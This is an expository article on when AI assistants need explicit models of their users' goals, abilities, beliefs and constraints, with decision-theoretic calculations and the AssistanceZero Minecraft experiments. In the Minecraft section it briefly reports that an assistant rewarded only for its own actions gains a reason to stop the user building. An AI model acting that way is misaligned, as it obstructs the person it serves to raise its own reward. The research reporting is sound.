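# When an assistant needs an explicit model of its user, and how to build and test one

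## What a user model is and what an assistant cannot observe

A user model is any part of a computer system that represents facts about the user and helps determine what the system does. Tutoring programs, recommender systems, coding agents and chat assistants all have one in some form. They need one because they observe only the user's requests and behaviour, while whether their help is good or harmful depends in large part on facts about the user that they cannot observe.

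Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a room at a hotel that has no lift, and the only free room is on an upper floor. The request reads the same whether or not the traveller can climb stairs. If they can, the assistant should book the room, but if they can't, that booking is worse than none and the assistant should look elsewhere. The traveller's ability to climb stairs is a *hidden variable*, which means it affects the outcome but the assistant cannot observe it directly.

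An assistant can sometimes infer a hidden variable from evidence it already has. For example, if the traveller requested step-free access in every past booking, their need for it is *inferable information*. If nothing on file is relevant, it is *ask-only information*, which only the traveller can supply.

### Four kinds of hidden fact

The stairs example concerns the user's ability, but a booking request can just as easily leave out the user's goals, beliefs and constraints, any of which can change the right action.

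A goal is what the user is trying to bring about. One traveller wants any bed close to an early train, while another wants a particular hotel because they once spent a happy week there. If the hotel is full, the first would be glad to stay next door, and the second would probably rather change the dates. Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, give a similar example from course advising. A student asks whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester, and the answer is no. A helpful advisor says more than "no", but what else to say depends on whether the student wants that course with Smith (who will teach it next year), the course with any professor (Professor Jones is teaching it) or any course with Smith (who is teaching something else).

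An ability is what the user can do and how well. Limited memory, for example, is much harder to observe than trouble with stairs. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant for users with limited memory, where the limit is a number that varies from person to person. The assistant can do nothing, hint at an action or give a memory hint. Interventions have a downside, so the best choice for a forgetful user is a nuisance to someone with a good memory.

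Beliefs are what the user takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. The traveller may assume that the hotel has a lift because every other hotel in the chain has one. They will then not mention stairs, and an assistant would be wrong to infer from their silence that stairs are no problem. It can help by telling them before booking that the hotel has no lift. *Assisted Perception* (2020) presents a method for correcting this kind of error. Its assistant changes what the user sees and leaves the user's controls alone, choosing the observation that should bring the user's beliefs about the situation into line with its own.

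A constraint is a limit on what the user can do or accept, whatever the user prefers. For example, if an employer won't pay for rooms without free cancellation, booking one would be wrong even if the traveller loved the hotel. Constraints overlap with abilities, since a person who cannot climb stairs is also limited in which rooms they can use. The distinction is still useful because an assistant can sometimes make up for a missing ability, such as by arranging a porter or giving a reminder, but it has to work within a constraint. A constraint also differs from a preference, which a low enough price might outweigh.

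Asking the user does not always settle these questions. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, treat a user's traits as an internal state made up of hidden values, some of which the user may be unable to observe either. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, cited psychological experiments in which people described their own thinking inaccurately, and concluded that a program should not rely too heavily on answers to direct questions.

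### Explicit and implicit models

An *explicit user model* is a separate part of the system that represents or predicts the user's goals, abilities, beliefs or constraints, and that a developer can inspect or test on its own. An *implicit user model* is information about the user spread through a trained system's parameters (the numbers set by training) or activations (the numbers computed as the system processes an input), with no part set aside for it. Real systems fall at various points between the two.

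The most explicit kind of user model is a stored profile. Rich's program Grundy, which recommended novels, kept a profile of each user. Each entry had an attribute, a value, a confidence rating, and the reasons for the entry. A developer who found a wrong entry could read why it was there and correct only that entry.

A probability table is a little less direct. For each possible goal or ability, it gives the chance of each thing the user might do, such as how often a person who cannot climb stairs asks about a lift. Every number can be inspected, but the program can draw a conclusion about this traveller only by combining the table with what the traveller has done.

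A neural network with an output trained to predict the user's goal is further along. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the block-building game Minecraft without seeing the plan. Its network has four outputs, which give the assistant's next action, an estimate of how well things will go from here, a prediction of the user's next action, and a prediction of the goal, as a probability for each type of block at each position in the world. A developer can score the goal prediction on its own by comparing the predicted house with the real plan. But the user model is explicit only in that output, because the layers that produce the prediction serve all four outputs and nobody can read the user's plan off them line by line.

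A language model's activations are at the implicit end. A model that has learned to continue text written by many kinds of people probably has to infer who is writing and what they want, but no part of it is dedicated to doing so. Laidlaw and colleagues built a smaller example in Minecraft. They generated ten thousand building sessions, removed the information about the goal, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. The network could predict builders' actions without ever producing a description of what they were building. A researcher can make part of an implicit model explicit by training a second program to read some fact about the user from the activations. That fact can then be tested, though the assistant itself has not changed.

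This also applies to systems that aren't neural networks. Rich observed that most systems contain some model of their users, "even if only implicitly", and gave the example of game-playing programs whose search procedures assume the opponent will always make the best possible move. That assumption about a person is often false. Kass and Finin were more interested in models that form a separate module, serve several purposes, use an expressive representation and can describe classes of people as well as individuals. A system can have some of these properties without the others, which is another reason to treat explicitness as a matter of degree.

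The older literature also uses "explicit" and "implicit" to describe how a system acquires its model. Kass and Finin call acquisition explicit when the user or designer supplies the information and implicit when the program infers it from behaviour. A profile that a program builds from a user's clicks is therefore acquired implicitly, but it is still an explicit user model because it is stored in one place where someone can look at it.

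### Policies, rewards and hidden states

The standard mathematics treats assistance as a series of decisions. At each step, the world is in a state *s* and the assistant takes an action *a*. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. A *reward*, R(s, a), measures how good the outcome is for the user. A *transition function*, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*. If the assistant could see the whole state, this would be a Markov decision process, and solving it would mean finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

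The assistant cannot see whether the traveller climbs stairs, so it faces a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This adds a set of possible observations and a function O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*. In the hotel case, the states "can climb" and "cannot climb" produce the same observation, the traveller's request. At best, the assistant can assign a probability to each state and choose the action with the best expected outcome under those probabilities, which are called its belief. Asking the traveller a question is also an action. It brings no reward by itself, but the answer may help the assistant tell the two states apart.

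Gori and colleagues break the interaction into rounds of four turns:

```
user observes  →  user acts  →  assistant observes  →  assistant acts
      ↑                                                     |
      └──────────────────── next round ─────────────────────┘
```

The traveller looks at a list of hotels and types a request. The assistant reads the request and then books a hotel, asks a question or suggests something else. What the assistant does is part of what the traveller observes next. Each side updates its internal state when it observes something, and each action changes the task they share.

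*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, first published in 2007) treats the assistant's problem as a POMDP in which the user's goal is the hidden part. In a longer 2014 paper, Fern and colleagues proved that choosing the best action in this narrow version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the effect of every action is certain. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast general solution.

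A POMDP of this kind treats the user as part of the environment, whereas an *assistance game* treats the user as a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ (theta) stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, but the robot knows only how likely each value is and has to learn more from what the human does.

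In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The user first makes two items while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. A user with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and, if acting alone, would make two of them, worth 1.02 against 1.00 for one of each. An assistant that began with every θ equally likely would take the two staples as a sign that θ lies anywhere below a half, and would make ninety staples, worth 45.9 to this user. If the user instead makes one of each, and the assistant reads that as a nearly even preference, it makes fifty of each, worth 50. So the user does better by giving up a little reward at first to inform the assistant. A model that treats the user as part of the environment leaves out any reason for the user to do this.

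Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single POMDP, and that at least one best pair depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. The assistant does not need a part that stores this belief, however. It can also get better at the game by *model-free learning*, which means learning by trial and error which actions lead to high reward, without learning to predict the user or the world. A system that solves the game may therefore have an explicit user model or an implicit one.

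Of the four kinds of hidden fact, goals are the easiest to represent in the game because θ encodes them directly. A modeller can represent a constraint as a very low reward for breaking it. Abilities and beliefs are harder to represent. They change what the user does without changing what the user wants, so they belong in the user's policy or in the hidden part of the state.

To learn from the user's actions, the assistant also needs an account of how people with a given θ behave. The usual choice is the *noisily rational user*, who picks better actions more often than worse ones but makes random errors. In the common Boltzmann version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so the user chooses almost at random between actions of nearly equal value and rarely makes a bad mistake. Real people also forget, misread screens and deliberately teach. *Misspecification*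 is a mismatch between assumed and actual user behavior. Developers can also turn such an account into a *user simulator*, a program (now usually a language model) that plays the user in training or testing. Laidlaw and colleagues made theirs by combining imitation of five people's recorded building sessions with a search for good moves.

### From student models to present assistants

Some of the earliest user models were models of students. John Self's *Student Models in Computer-Aided Instruction* appeared in 1974. A few years later, Carr and Goldstein's *Overlays* described a coach for the maze game Hunt the Wumpus. The coach included a program that played expertly, and it modelled the student as a set of hypotheses about which of the expert's skills the student had. This kind of model, called an overlay, can represent missing knowledge but not mistaken knowledge, so other tutors added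 a library of known errors, or "bugs". VanLehn's *Student Modelling* (1987) reports that researchers analysed several thousand subtraction tests by hand to compile a library of 104 bugs. If a pupil had a bug that was not in the library, the program would try to explain the pupil's answers with a combination of other bugs, and might misdiagnose the pupil completely. VanLehn compares student modelling to medicine, where a doctor infers a hidden disease from visible symptoms.

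A second line of work came from programs that hold conversations. Kobsa and Wahlster (1988), in their *Preface* to a journal issue on the subject, date the start of the field to either 1978, when Allen, Cohen and Perrault began publishing on the intentions behind what speakers say, or 1979, when Rich described Grundy. They also mention forerunners back to 1974. Rich starts with the example of a librarian who is asked for books on China. The right books depend on whether the person is a child, a tourist or a scholar, and the librarian infers most of this from a few clues. Grundy did the same with *stereotypes*, clusters of traits that a single clue could trigger. Given the name John, it assumed the user was a man, and from that it assumed a tolerance for violence in novels and little taste for romance. The method was fast but could be badly wrong about an individual, so Grundy gave each guess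 a confidence rating and let better evidence override it. In *Users are individuals* (1983), Rich argued that users often vary too much for one model of the typical user to serve them all. By 1989, Kass and Finin blamed much of the frustration of using computers on programs that lack "a good model of who they are talking to", but they thought user models viable for the time being only where the range of interaction was wide and a wrong guess did little harm.

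Later researchers turned to probability. *The Lumiere Project* (1998) reports that Microsoft's Office Assistant descended from a prototype with a Bayesian user model, and work on POMDPs and assistance games followed. General assistants are mostly built differently. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, developers first train a network to predict a large body of human-made text or code, then train it to imitate good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the responses that human raters prefer. No step creates a separate component for the user, so whatever the resulting model represents about the person typing is implicit, unless a developer adds something like a stored profile. Laidlaw and colleagues object that rating single responses gives a model little incentive to stay uncertain about what the user wants and discourages it from asking.

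## Deciding whether an explicit model is worth having

A user model can improve an assistant's help only by changing what the assistant does. This puts a ceiling on the model's value, and a designer can estimate the ceiling before building anything. Take the reward the assistant could expect if it always knew the hidden fact. Subtract the reward it could expect from the best single policy, meaning the one course of action that does best on average when every user gets the same treatment. With *h* for the hidden fact and *a* for the action, the ceiling is:

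```
E_h[ max_a R(a, h) ]  −  max_a E_h[ R(a, h) ]
```

Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. No model of *h* can be worth more than this, because no model can do better than being right about *h* every time.

### What knowing is worth in the hotel case

Suppose 90% of travellers can climb stairs and 10% cannot. The cheap hotel has no lift. It is worth 10 to a traveller who can climb and −100 to one who arrives and cannot reach the room. A step-free hotel costs more and is worth 7 to everybody.

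| What the assistant books | Can climb (90%) | Cannot climb (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap hotel for everyone | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Step-free hotel for everyone | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The better hotel for each traveller | 10 | 7 | 9.7 |

The best single policy is to book the step-free hotel for everyone, which earns 7 per booking. Knowing who can climb raises that to 9.7, a gain of 2.7. All of the gain goes to travellers who can climb, because they get the cheaper hotel. Travellers who can't climb are already safe under the default, and they are the ones harmed if a model wrongly judges that they can.

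High stakes alone do not require a model when a good default exists. If the step-free hotel were worth 9.5 to everyone, knowing who needs it would be worth only 0.45, although a wrong booking would do as much harm as before. Changing the −100 to −1,000 would not raise that value either, because the default never incurs that loss. Knowing is worth most when every default is bad. If the step-free hotel were worth −1, booking either hotel for everyone would have the same expected value, and knowing would be worth 9.9.

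Real evidence is less reliable than this. Suppose the assistant has a signal, perhaps based on past bookings, that flags 80% of the travellers who cannot climb and wrongly flags 10% of those who can. It books the step-free hotel for anyone flagged and the cheap one for the rest:

```
can climb, not flagged        0.81 ×   10  =   8.10
can climb, flagged            0.09 ×    7  =   0.63
cannot climb, flagged         0.08 ×    7  =   0.56
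cannot climb, not flagged     0.02 × −100  =  −2.00

7.29
```

The signal adds 0.29 to the default's 7, about a ninth of the ceiling. If *p* is the chance that a traveller cannot climb, the cheap hotel is worth 10 − 110*p*, which beats 7 only if *p* is below 3/110, or about 2.7%. Among travellers without a flag, *p* is 0.02/0.83, or 2.4%, so the cheap hotel is only slightly better than the default for them. If the signal flagged 75% of those who cannot climb instead of 80%, *p* would be 3.0% and the assistant would do better to ignore the signal.

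A more cautious signal might flag 95% of travellers who cannot climb and wrongly flag 40% of those who can. It would classify only 63.5% of travellers correctly, against 89% for the first signal. Yet using it would yield 8.09, a gain of 1.09, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick the less useful signal.

Raising the stakes makes an imperfect model less useful. With a loss of 1,000, the cheap hotel is the better choice only when *p* is below 0.3%, and neither signal can bring it that low.

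### Differences between people that do not matter

Users can differ a great deal without giving the assistant any reason to treat them differently. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) illustrates this with two invented marketing experiments. A company sends customers one of two text messages, A or B, and the response depends on a measure of income, *x*, that averages 5. In the first experiment, A brings in 22 + 0.5*x* and B brings in 34 − 1.5*x*. The lines cross at *x* = 6, so richer customers should get A and the rest B. Choosing by income earns 26.9 on average, against 26.5 for sending everyone B. In the second, A brings in 17 + 0.5*x* and B brings in 39 − 1.5*x*. Income changes the effect of the message exactly as much as before, but the lines cross at *x* = 11, far above almost every customer's income, so B is best for practically everyone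 and choosing by income gains nothing.

They also derive a formula for two treatments whose results vary from person to person along a normal curve. Let Δ be the gap between the two averages, σ the spread of results within each treatment, and ρ the correlation between one person's results under the two treatments. The gain from choosing correctly for each person, over giving everyone the better treatment, is

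```
gain = τ·φ(Δ/τ) − Δ·[1 − Φ(Δ/τ)],   where τ = σ·√(2(1 − ρ))
```

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The gain rises with σ and falls with Δ and the correlation ρ. Suppose the averages differ by 2 and the spread is 3. If results under the two treatments are unrelated, choosing for each person gains 0.88. If ρ is 0.9, so that people who do well under one treatment nearly always do well under the other, it gains 0.04. Knowing that some users are generally harder to help than others is therefore of little use unless it also indicates which kind of help suits them.

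Shchetkina and Berman then tested five common personalisation methods on two field experiments that used text messages to encourage flu vaccination. One tried 22 messages on about 690,000 Walmart customers, and the other tried 19 on about 75,000 patients of two American health systems. On average, the messages raised vaccination by only about two percentage points over sending nothing. In both studies, about a third of people sent the best single message got vaccinated. Choosing a message for each person did 4% better than sending everyone the best one in the Walmart study, and 18% better in the health-system study. Personalisation can only use differences between people that the data reveal, and they attribute much of the gap between the studies to the health systems' better data about each patient, which included past flu vaccinations.

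Other researchers' results vary just as widely. Shchetkina and Berman cite gains of over 100% in some settings. But in one study of free-trial lengths, giving everyone the shortest trial beat the targeting methods. In another study, targeting ranged from 31% worse than the best uniform policy to 15% better, depending on the data. A designer should therefore compare a personalised assistant with the best uniform policy, since an average or outdated default is much easier to beat.

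### A procedure

The calculation suggests five checks, roughly in order of how cheap they are to make.

1. Does the hidden fact change the best action? List its possible values and write down the best action for each. If the same action wins every time, the assistant does not need to know the fact.
2. Is there a default that serves everyone well? Work out the gap between full knowledge and the best default, multiply by the number of times the assistant will face the choice, and compare the result with the cost of building and maintaining a model. Improving the default may be cheaper. Raising the step-free hotel from 7 to 9.5 gives every traveller nearly as much as perfect knowledge would have given them on average.
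3. Does any available evidence bear on the fact? It has to move the assistant's belief past the point where the best action changes, which is 2.7% in the hotel case. Evidence that moves the belief from 10% to 5% changes nothing.
4. Is asking costly or unreliable? If travellers answer truthfully, asking all of them beats the 80% signal as long as the question costs each of them less than 2.41. Inference is more attractive when people cannot answer accurately or would face too many questions, and a later section deals with the price of asking.
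5. Are errors hard to undo? Suppose a traveller who cannot climb can move next door at no charge, so that a wrong booking is worth 0 instead of −100. The cheap hotel for everyone then earns 9, knowing is worth 0.7, and the assistant can simply correct its mistakes.

A fact that fails either of the first two checks needs no model. If it fails the third, a model could not work, at least until there is better evidence. The last two checks are about alternatives and require judgement. Irreversible errors are a reason to know the fact in advance, but they also require stronger evidence, as the loss of 1,000 showed. When the stakes are high and the evidence is weak, the assistant should keep to the default or ask.

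The numbers in these calculations will often be guesses, but a designer can vary them and see whether the decision changes. In the hotel case, the ceiling stays at 2.7 for any loss greater than 20, so the designer can calculate it without an exact figure for how bad it is to be stranded at the foot of the stairs. The value of the imperfect signal, however, depends heavily on that figure.

### What a competent agent must already contain

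If a hidden fact passes these checks, the assistant's behavior should depend on it. The developer may not need to build a separate model of that fact, however, since a system trained to do well might learn the necessary information on its own. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently competent agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

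The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, every state is reachable from every other, and the probability P of each transition stays the same over time. The agent receives a goal and picks its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ measures its failure rate.

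From such an agent's choices alone, it is possible to calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability, with an error of at most

```
|P̂ − P|  ≤  √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

With P = 0.5, *n* = 51 and no failures, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.14. Relative to P, the bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error can be about 0.02, twice the probability. An agent could therefore be very capable and still have no usable estimate of how often a rare disaster happens.

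The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a lift might come with some unknown probability when someone presses the button. The agent succeeds if it first moves left and the lift comes at most *k* times in fifty presses, or if it first moves right and the lift comes more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the likelier option. As *k* increases, its first move switches from right to left when *k* is near fifty times the true probability. Finding the switch requires only the agent's first move for each *k*, so nobody has to carry out the fifty presses.

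Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience handled deeper goals, and the error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

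By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be optimal without containing any information about the transition probabilities, because it only has to rank its actions. If one hotel has a 60% chance of suiting the traveller and another has a 50% chance, the agent should book the first, just as it should if the chances were 99% and 1%. A recommender that maximises only the chance of the next click is close to this case, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to contain a predictive model of the user.

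The original theorem does not cover hidden states, which are the main difficulty for an assistant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose randomly among actions. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for each either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices reveal nothing. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

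This extension is weaker than it looks. The goals in the proof refer to the true states, which the agent may never see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it. The goals also have no time limit, so after its first move the agent can achieve them as well as possible by moving at random, which will eventually take it everywhere. Cifuentes points out that the theorem may fail if the agent is penalized for delay. It does fail in general if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. In the extreme case where all states look alike, the best policy does not depend on the transition probabilities. Developers often train assistants on ratings, clicks and other observed signals, which is closer to the case where the theorem fails.

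*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) contains a result that fits hidden user facts better. Suppose two travellers send the same request. One has always booked step-free rooms, and the other has often stayed on the third floor. The assistant must bet on whether each would turn back at the stairs, and the true chances are 90% for the first and 10% for the second. If its memory does not distinguish the two histories, it has to bet the same way on both, and it will be right 50% of the time on average instead of 90%, losing 44% of the success it could have had. In general, Nayebi proved that an agent whose average losses are low enough must have a memory that separates histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

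The theorem requires no finer distinction than that. Nayebi also proved that two agents can make the same choices on every even-odds bet even though their probabilities differ. Offering the same bet at many different odds reveals the exact probabilities. In the hotel case, the assistant has to know only whether a traveller is above or below 2.7%, and the task doesn't reward it for knowing more. If no traveller in its training data has trouble with stairs, it isn't rewarded for making even that distinction.

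### When the environment includes a user

We can apply the theorem of Richens and colleagues to an assistant by counting the user as part of the environment. The transition probabilities then include the user's reactions. An assistant that could steer a long booking conversation to many outcomes would have to encode how likely the traveller is to accept an offer, object or give up. It would then have a user model that the developer did not design.

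But the theorem requires transition probabilities that stay the same, an assumption that people fit poorly. Gori and colleagues explain that what happens after the assistant acts depends partly on the user's policy, so if the user learns or changes strategy, the environment changes too. What an assistant has learned by trial and error can then become outdated. The assistant may also misjudge its own work, because a user who has learned to compensate for its bad choices makes them look good. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about teams, where a simple predictive model treats changes in a partner's behaviour as noise. The paper proposes pairing that model with an explicit model of the other agents.

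The assumption that every state is reachable from every other causes a less obvious problem. If the state includes a permanent trait such as "cannot climb stairs", no action can lead to "can climb stairs", and the assumption fails. Cifuentes keeps the assumption in the extension to hidden states. One could instead treat each traveller as a separate environment, but then the theorem covers only an assistant that is already competent with that particular traveller, not one that has just met them. Irreversible harm also breaks the assumption, since a traveller who misses a wedding cannot go back to the day before.

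The theorem also takes the goal as given. Richens and colleagues compare their method with the older problems of planning, which works out how to act from a goal and a model of the environment, and *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works out the goal from behaviour and a model. Their method works out the model from behaviour and a goal. An assistant usually has to discover the goal before the theorem applies, so the theorem does not guarantee that a competent assistant represents what its user wants.

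Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour. It does not show that the agent uses the information, for example in planning, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They still argue that the result favours building explicit models, because learning a model is unavoidable and an explicit one makes planning, inspection and safety checks easier. Those practical benefits would be just as strong a reason without the theorem. The theorem also gives some support to not building an explicit model, since a developer who could extract a model from a trained agent would have less need to build one beforehand.

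A separate model can still help an assistant become competent. The theorems concern agents that already perform well, however much training they needed. An assistant may have only a few minutes with a new user, but a developer can build what psychologists already know about memory or attention into the user model. The developer can also test that model separately, which matters most for rare facts such as trouble with stairs, because good average performance guarantees little about how the assistant handles them.

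### How much of the user to model

A designer who decides to represent the user still has to choose how fully. Gori and colleagues compare three kinds of system. Here is their comparison with the hotel case added:

| | Heuristics | Single-agent POMDP | Two-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the user | In the designer's rules only | Part of the environment, or a hidden variable | A separate agent with its own observations, beliefs and policy |
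| Hotel example | Always book step-free unless told otherwise | Estimate from past bookings whether the traveller can climb | Also allow for a traveller who words the request to suit the assistant |
| Main strength | Fast and simple | Handles uncertainty, with existing software to solve it | Covers teaching, communication and differing aims |
| What it gives up | Any plan beyond its rules | Users who adapt to the assistant | Exact solutions for most real problems |

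Heuristics can work well. Gori and colleagues give the example of a program that teaches foreign vocabulary and has to choose which word to show next. It can pick words at random, follow a fixed rule based on the learner's last answer, or estimate how likely the learner is to remember each word and plan from that. Random choice does reasonably well for a learner with a good memory, because it covers many words. Estimating recall helps more with a learner who has a poor memory and would forget most of the words if the program introduced them too fast.

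Their other example is software that sets how far the cursor moves for a given mouse movement. The simplest version applies a constant ratio. Others use the hand's speed, the positions of possible targets, or a running estimate of which target the user is aiming for. Most computers use a fixed function of the hand's movement, with no model of the user's goal. Gori and colleagues note that users quickly get used to this function because it is predictable. An assistant that keeps revising its guess about the user is less predictable, and the hotel calculation doesn't account for that.

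The two-agent model is the most faithful to how people and assistants affect each other, but also the hardest to solve. Even when both sides share one reward and the interaction has a fixed length, finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-complete, so only very small problems can be solved exactly. Gori and colleagues recommend that the designer start with two agents, writing down what the user sees, believes and wants, and then fix or simplify the user's policy so that the assistant has to solve only a single-agent problem. Unlike an assistant whose designer never thought about the user as an agent, this one can attribute some of the variation in what it observes to the user's goals or abilities. The framework suits well-defined tasks with one user and a fixed set of actions better than it suits open-ended work.

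Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023), in *Modeling needs user modeling*, argue that an assistant should model how its users think if they cannot state their goals in advance. A chemist designing a drug may not know all the properties the molecule should have, or may recognise a good candidate without being able to describe what makes it good. Asking the chemist doesn't help much, and any detail missing from the specification leaves room for a solution they don't want. The assistant has to work out the goal from how the chemist responds to its suggestions. This requires some account of the chemist's thinking, including which options they never consider and what they assume the assistant is trying to do.

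Çelikok and colleagues arrange user models in levels:

- At level 0, the user has no goal and simply reacts. They place most current systems here, recommenders in particular.
- At level 1, the user pursues a goal but does not think of the assistant as pursuing one. The assistant's suggestions may be right for that goal and still make no sense to the user.
- At level 2, the user also understands that the assistant has a goal. The assistant can then choose suggestions, or ways of presenting them, that the user will recognise as useful.
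- At level 3, the user also expects the assistant to interpret what they do. For example, someone might click "like" on a video partly to influence what the service recommends next.

Each level makes the model harder to fit and use. The assistant has little data on any one user, and users change as they learn. If the model assumes that the user plans several steps ahead, the assistant has to solve a planning problem every time it checks an explanation of the user's behaviour. Richer models are also harder to infer from behaviour, because an action might serve the user's goal directly or be meant to influence the assistant. Çelikok and colleagues call for research in their article and report no experiment of their own. They cite a 2022 study of molecular design in which reinforcement learning alone gave unsatisfactory results and even a simple way of involving the chemist helped. That result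 supports involving the user, but it is not evidence for the higher levels.

A designer can use the same calculation to choose a level. A level 2 model is worth having over a level 1 model only if it changes what the assistant does and the benefit to users outweighs the extra data, computation and mistakes. If a chemist would accept the same suggestions either way, level 1 is enough.

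## Helping without an explicit model, and how it compares

Even when a hidden fact matters, an assistant may be able to help without a separate model of it. It can learn from outcomes which actions work, practise with so many kinds of partner that a new user is not unusual, or widen the user's options and leave the choice to them. Researchers have tested all three approaches mainly in games, where a program can keep score and practise millions of times.

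### Learning from outcomes alone

The main argument for model-free learning is that it trains the assistant directly on the outcome developers care about. If they trained a hotel assistant on how well each trip went, they would not have to make assumptions about which facts about travellers matter or how travellers behave, so they could not get those assumptions wrong. If past bookings help predict which room will suit someone, a network with a memory can learn to use them, and the theorems in the previous section suggest that a good enough assistant sometimes has to use them.

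Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in their Minecraft building game. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. The user sees the plan of a house, while the assistant sees only the world and what the user does in it. An action that brings the world one step closer to the plan earns both players a point, and a wrong action loses them a point. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games. But real houses have a lot of structure, so the assistant can infer something about the rest from the first few blocks, and some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan.

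Their model-free method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that plays many games and gradually makes the more rewarding actions more likely. The assistant practised with a simulated user that imitated recorded human play. It then helped the same simulated user with 1,000 building tasks, using houses that were not in its training set. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. Without the plan, it was almost no help:

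| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search when in use | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

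Laidlaw and colleagues blame noise in the reward. The score depends on the user's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes loses a point. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so early in training it mostly learns to place none. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduces the noise but gives it a reason to stop the user from building so that it can do the work itself.

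AssistanceZero has the four outputs described earlier. In training, it combines them in a search:

1. It picks an action to consider, favouring actions that look good or that it has rarely tried.
2. It samples the user's action from its prediction of what the user will do.
3. It scores both actions by averaging over the plans it considers possible. If an empty position has a 70% chance of needing stone and a 30% chance of staying empty, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.
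4. It continues in this way until it reaches a situation that is new to the search, and uses its estimate of how well things will go from there.
5. After 100 such simulations, it acts, favouring the actions that the search chose most often. It also trains its action output to match the search's choices.

The training program trains the plan prediction using the real plan, which the assistant does not see during play. This provides much richer feedback than PPO gets from the score alone, because it includes the right answer for every position in the house.

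### What the Minecraft comparison leaves open

AssistanceZero differs from PPO in several ways. It predicts the plan, predicts the user, searches, and learns repeatedly from stored games, and it trained for 500 rounds while PPO trained for 300. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test AssistanceZero with just the plan prediction removed or just the user prediction removed, so nobody knows how much each contributes.

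The researchers also gave PPO a plan-prediction output. The best version with this output built 2.8% of the house, while the same version without it built 7.2%. Predicting the goal therefore seems to help little unless the assistant also uses the prediction to plan. AssistanceZero also needed memory, without which its share fell from 25% to about zero.

The last row of the table shows that the assistant performs just as well without search as with it, even though it then follows its action output and never consults its predictions of the plan or the user. This suggests that the explicit model was useful during training, and that the rest of the network implicitly learned what the assistant needed from it. A developer could remove the predictions from the finished assistant, although they might be worth keeping for inspection.

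PPO also relied on a user model, because it trained with a simulated user. Training took almost five million steps of play, while the recordings of real people covered 18 sessions with five subjects. A recommender with millions of daily clicks can learn from real outcomes, but an assistant without that much traffic has to train with a simulator, and any wrong assumptions the simulator makes about users will affect what the assistant learns.

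### Which simulated user to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight simulated users. Two learned to build houses by maximising the score. One of these used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates the standard noisily rational user, and the other used AlphaZero, the game-playing algorithm that AssistanceZero extends. Three imitated people, using recordings of them building alone, with an expert helper, or both. The last three combined an imitator with a search for good moves. These are the results for the two score-maximisers and the best of each other kind:

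| Simulated user | Prediction error | House built in 10 minutes | House built in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

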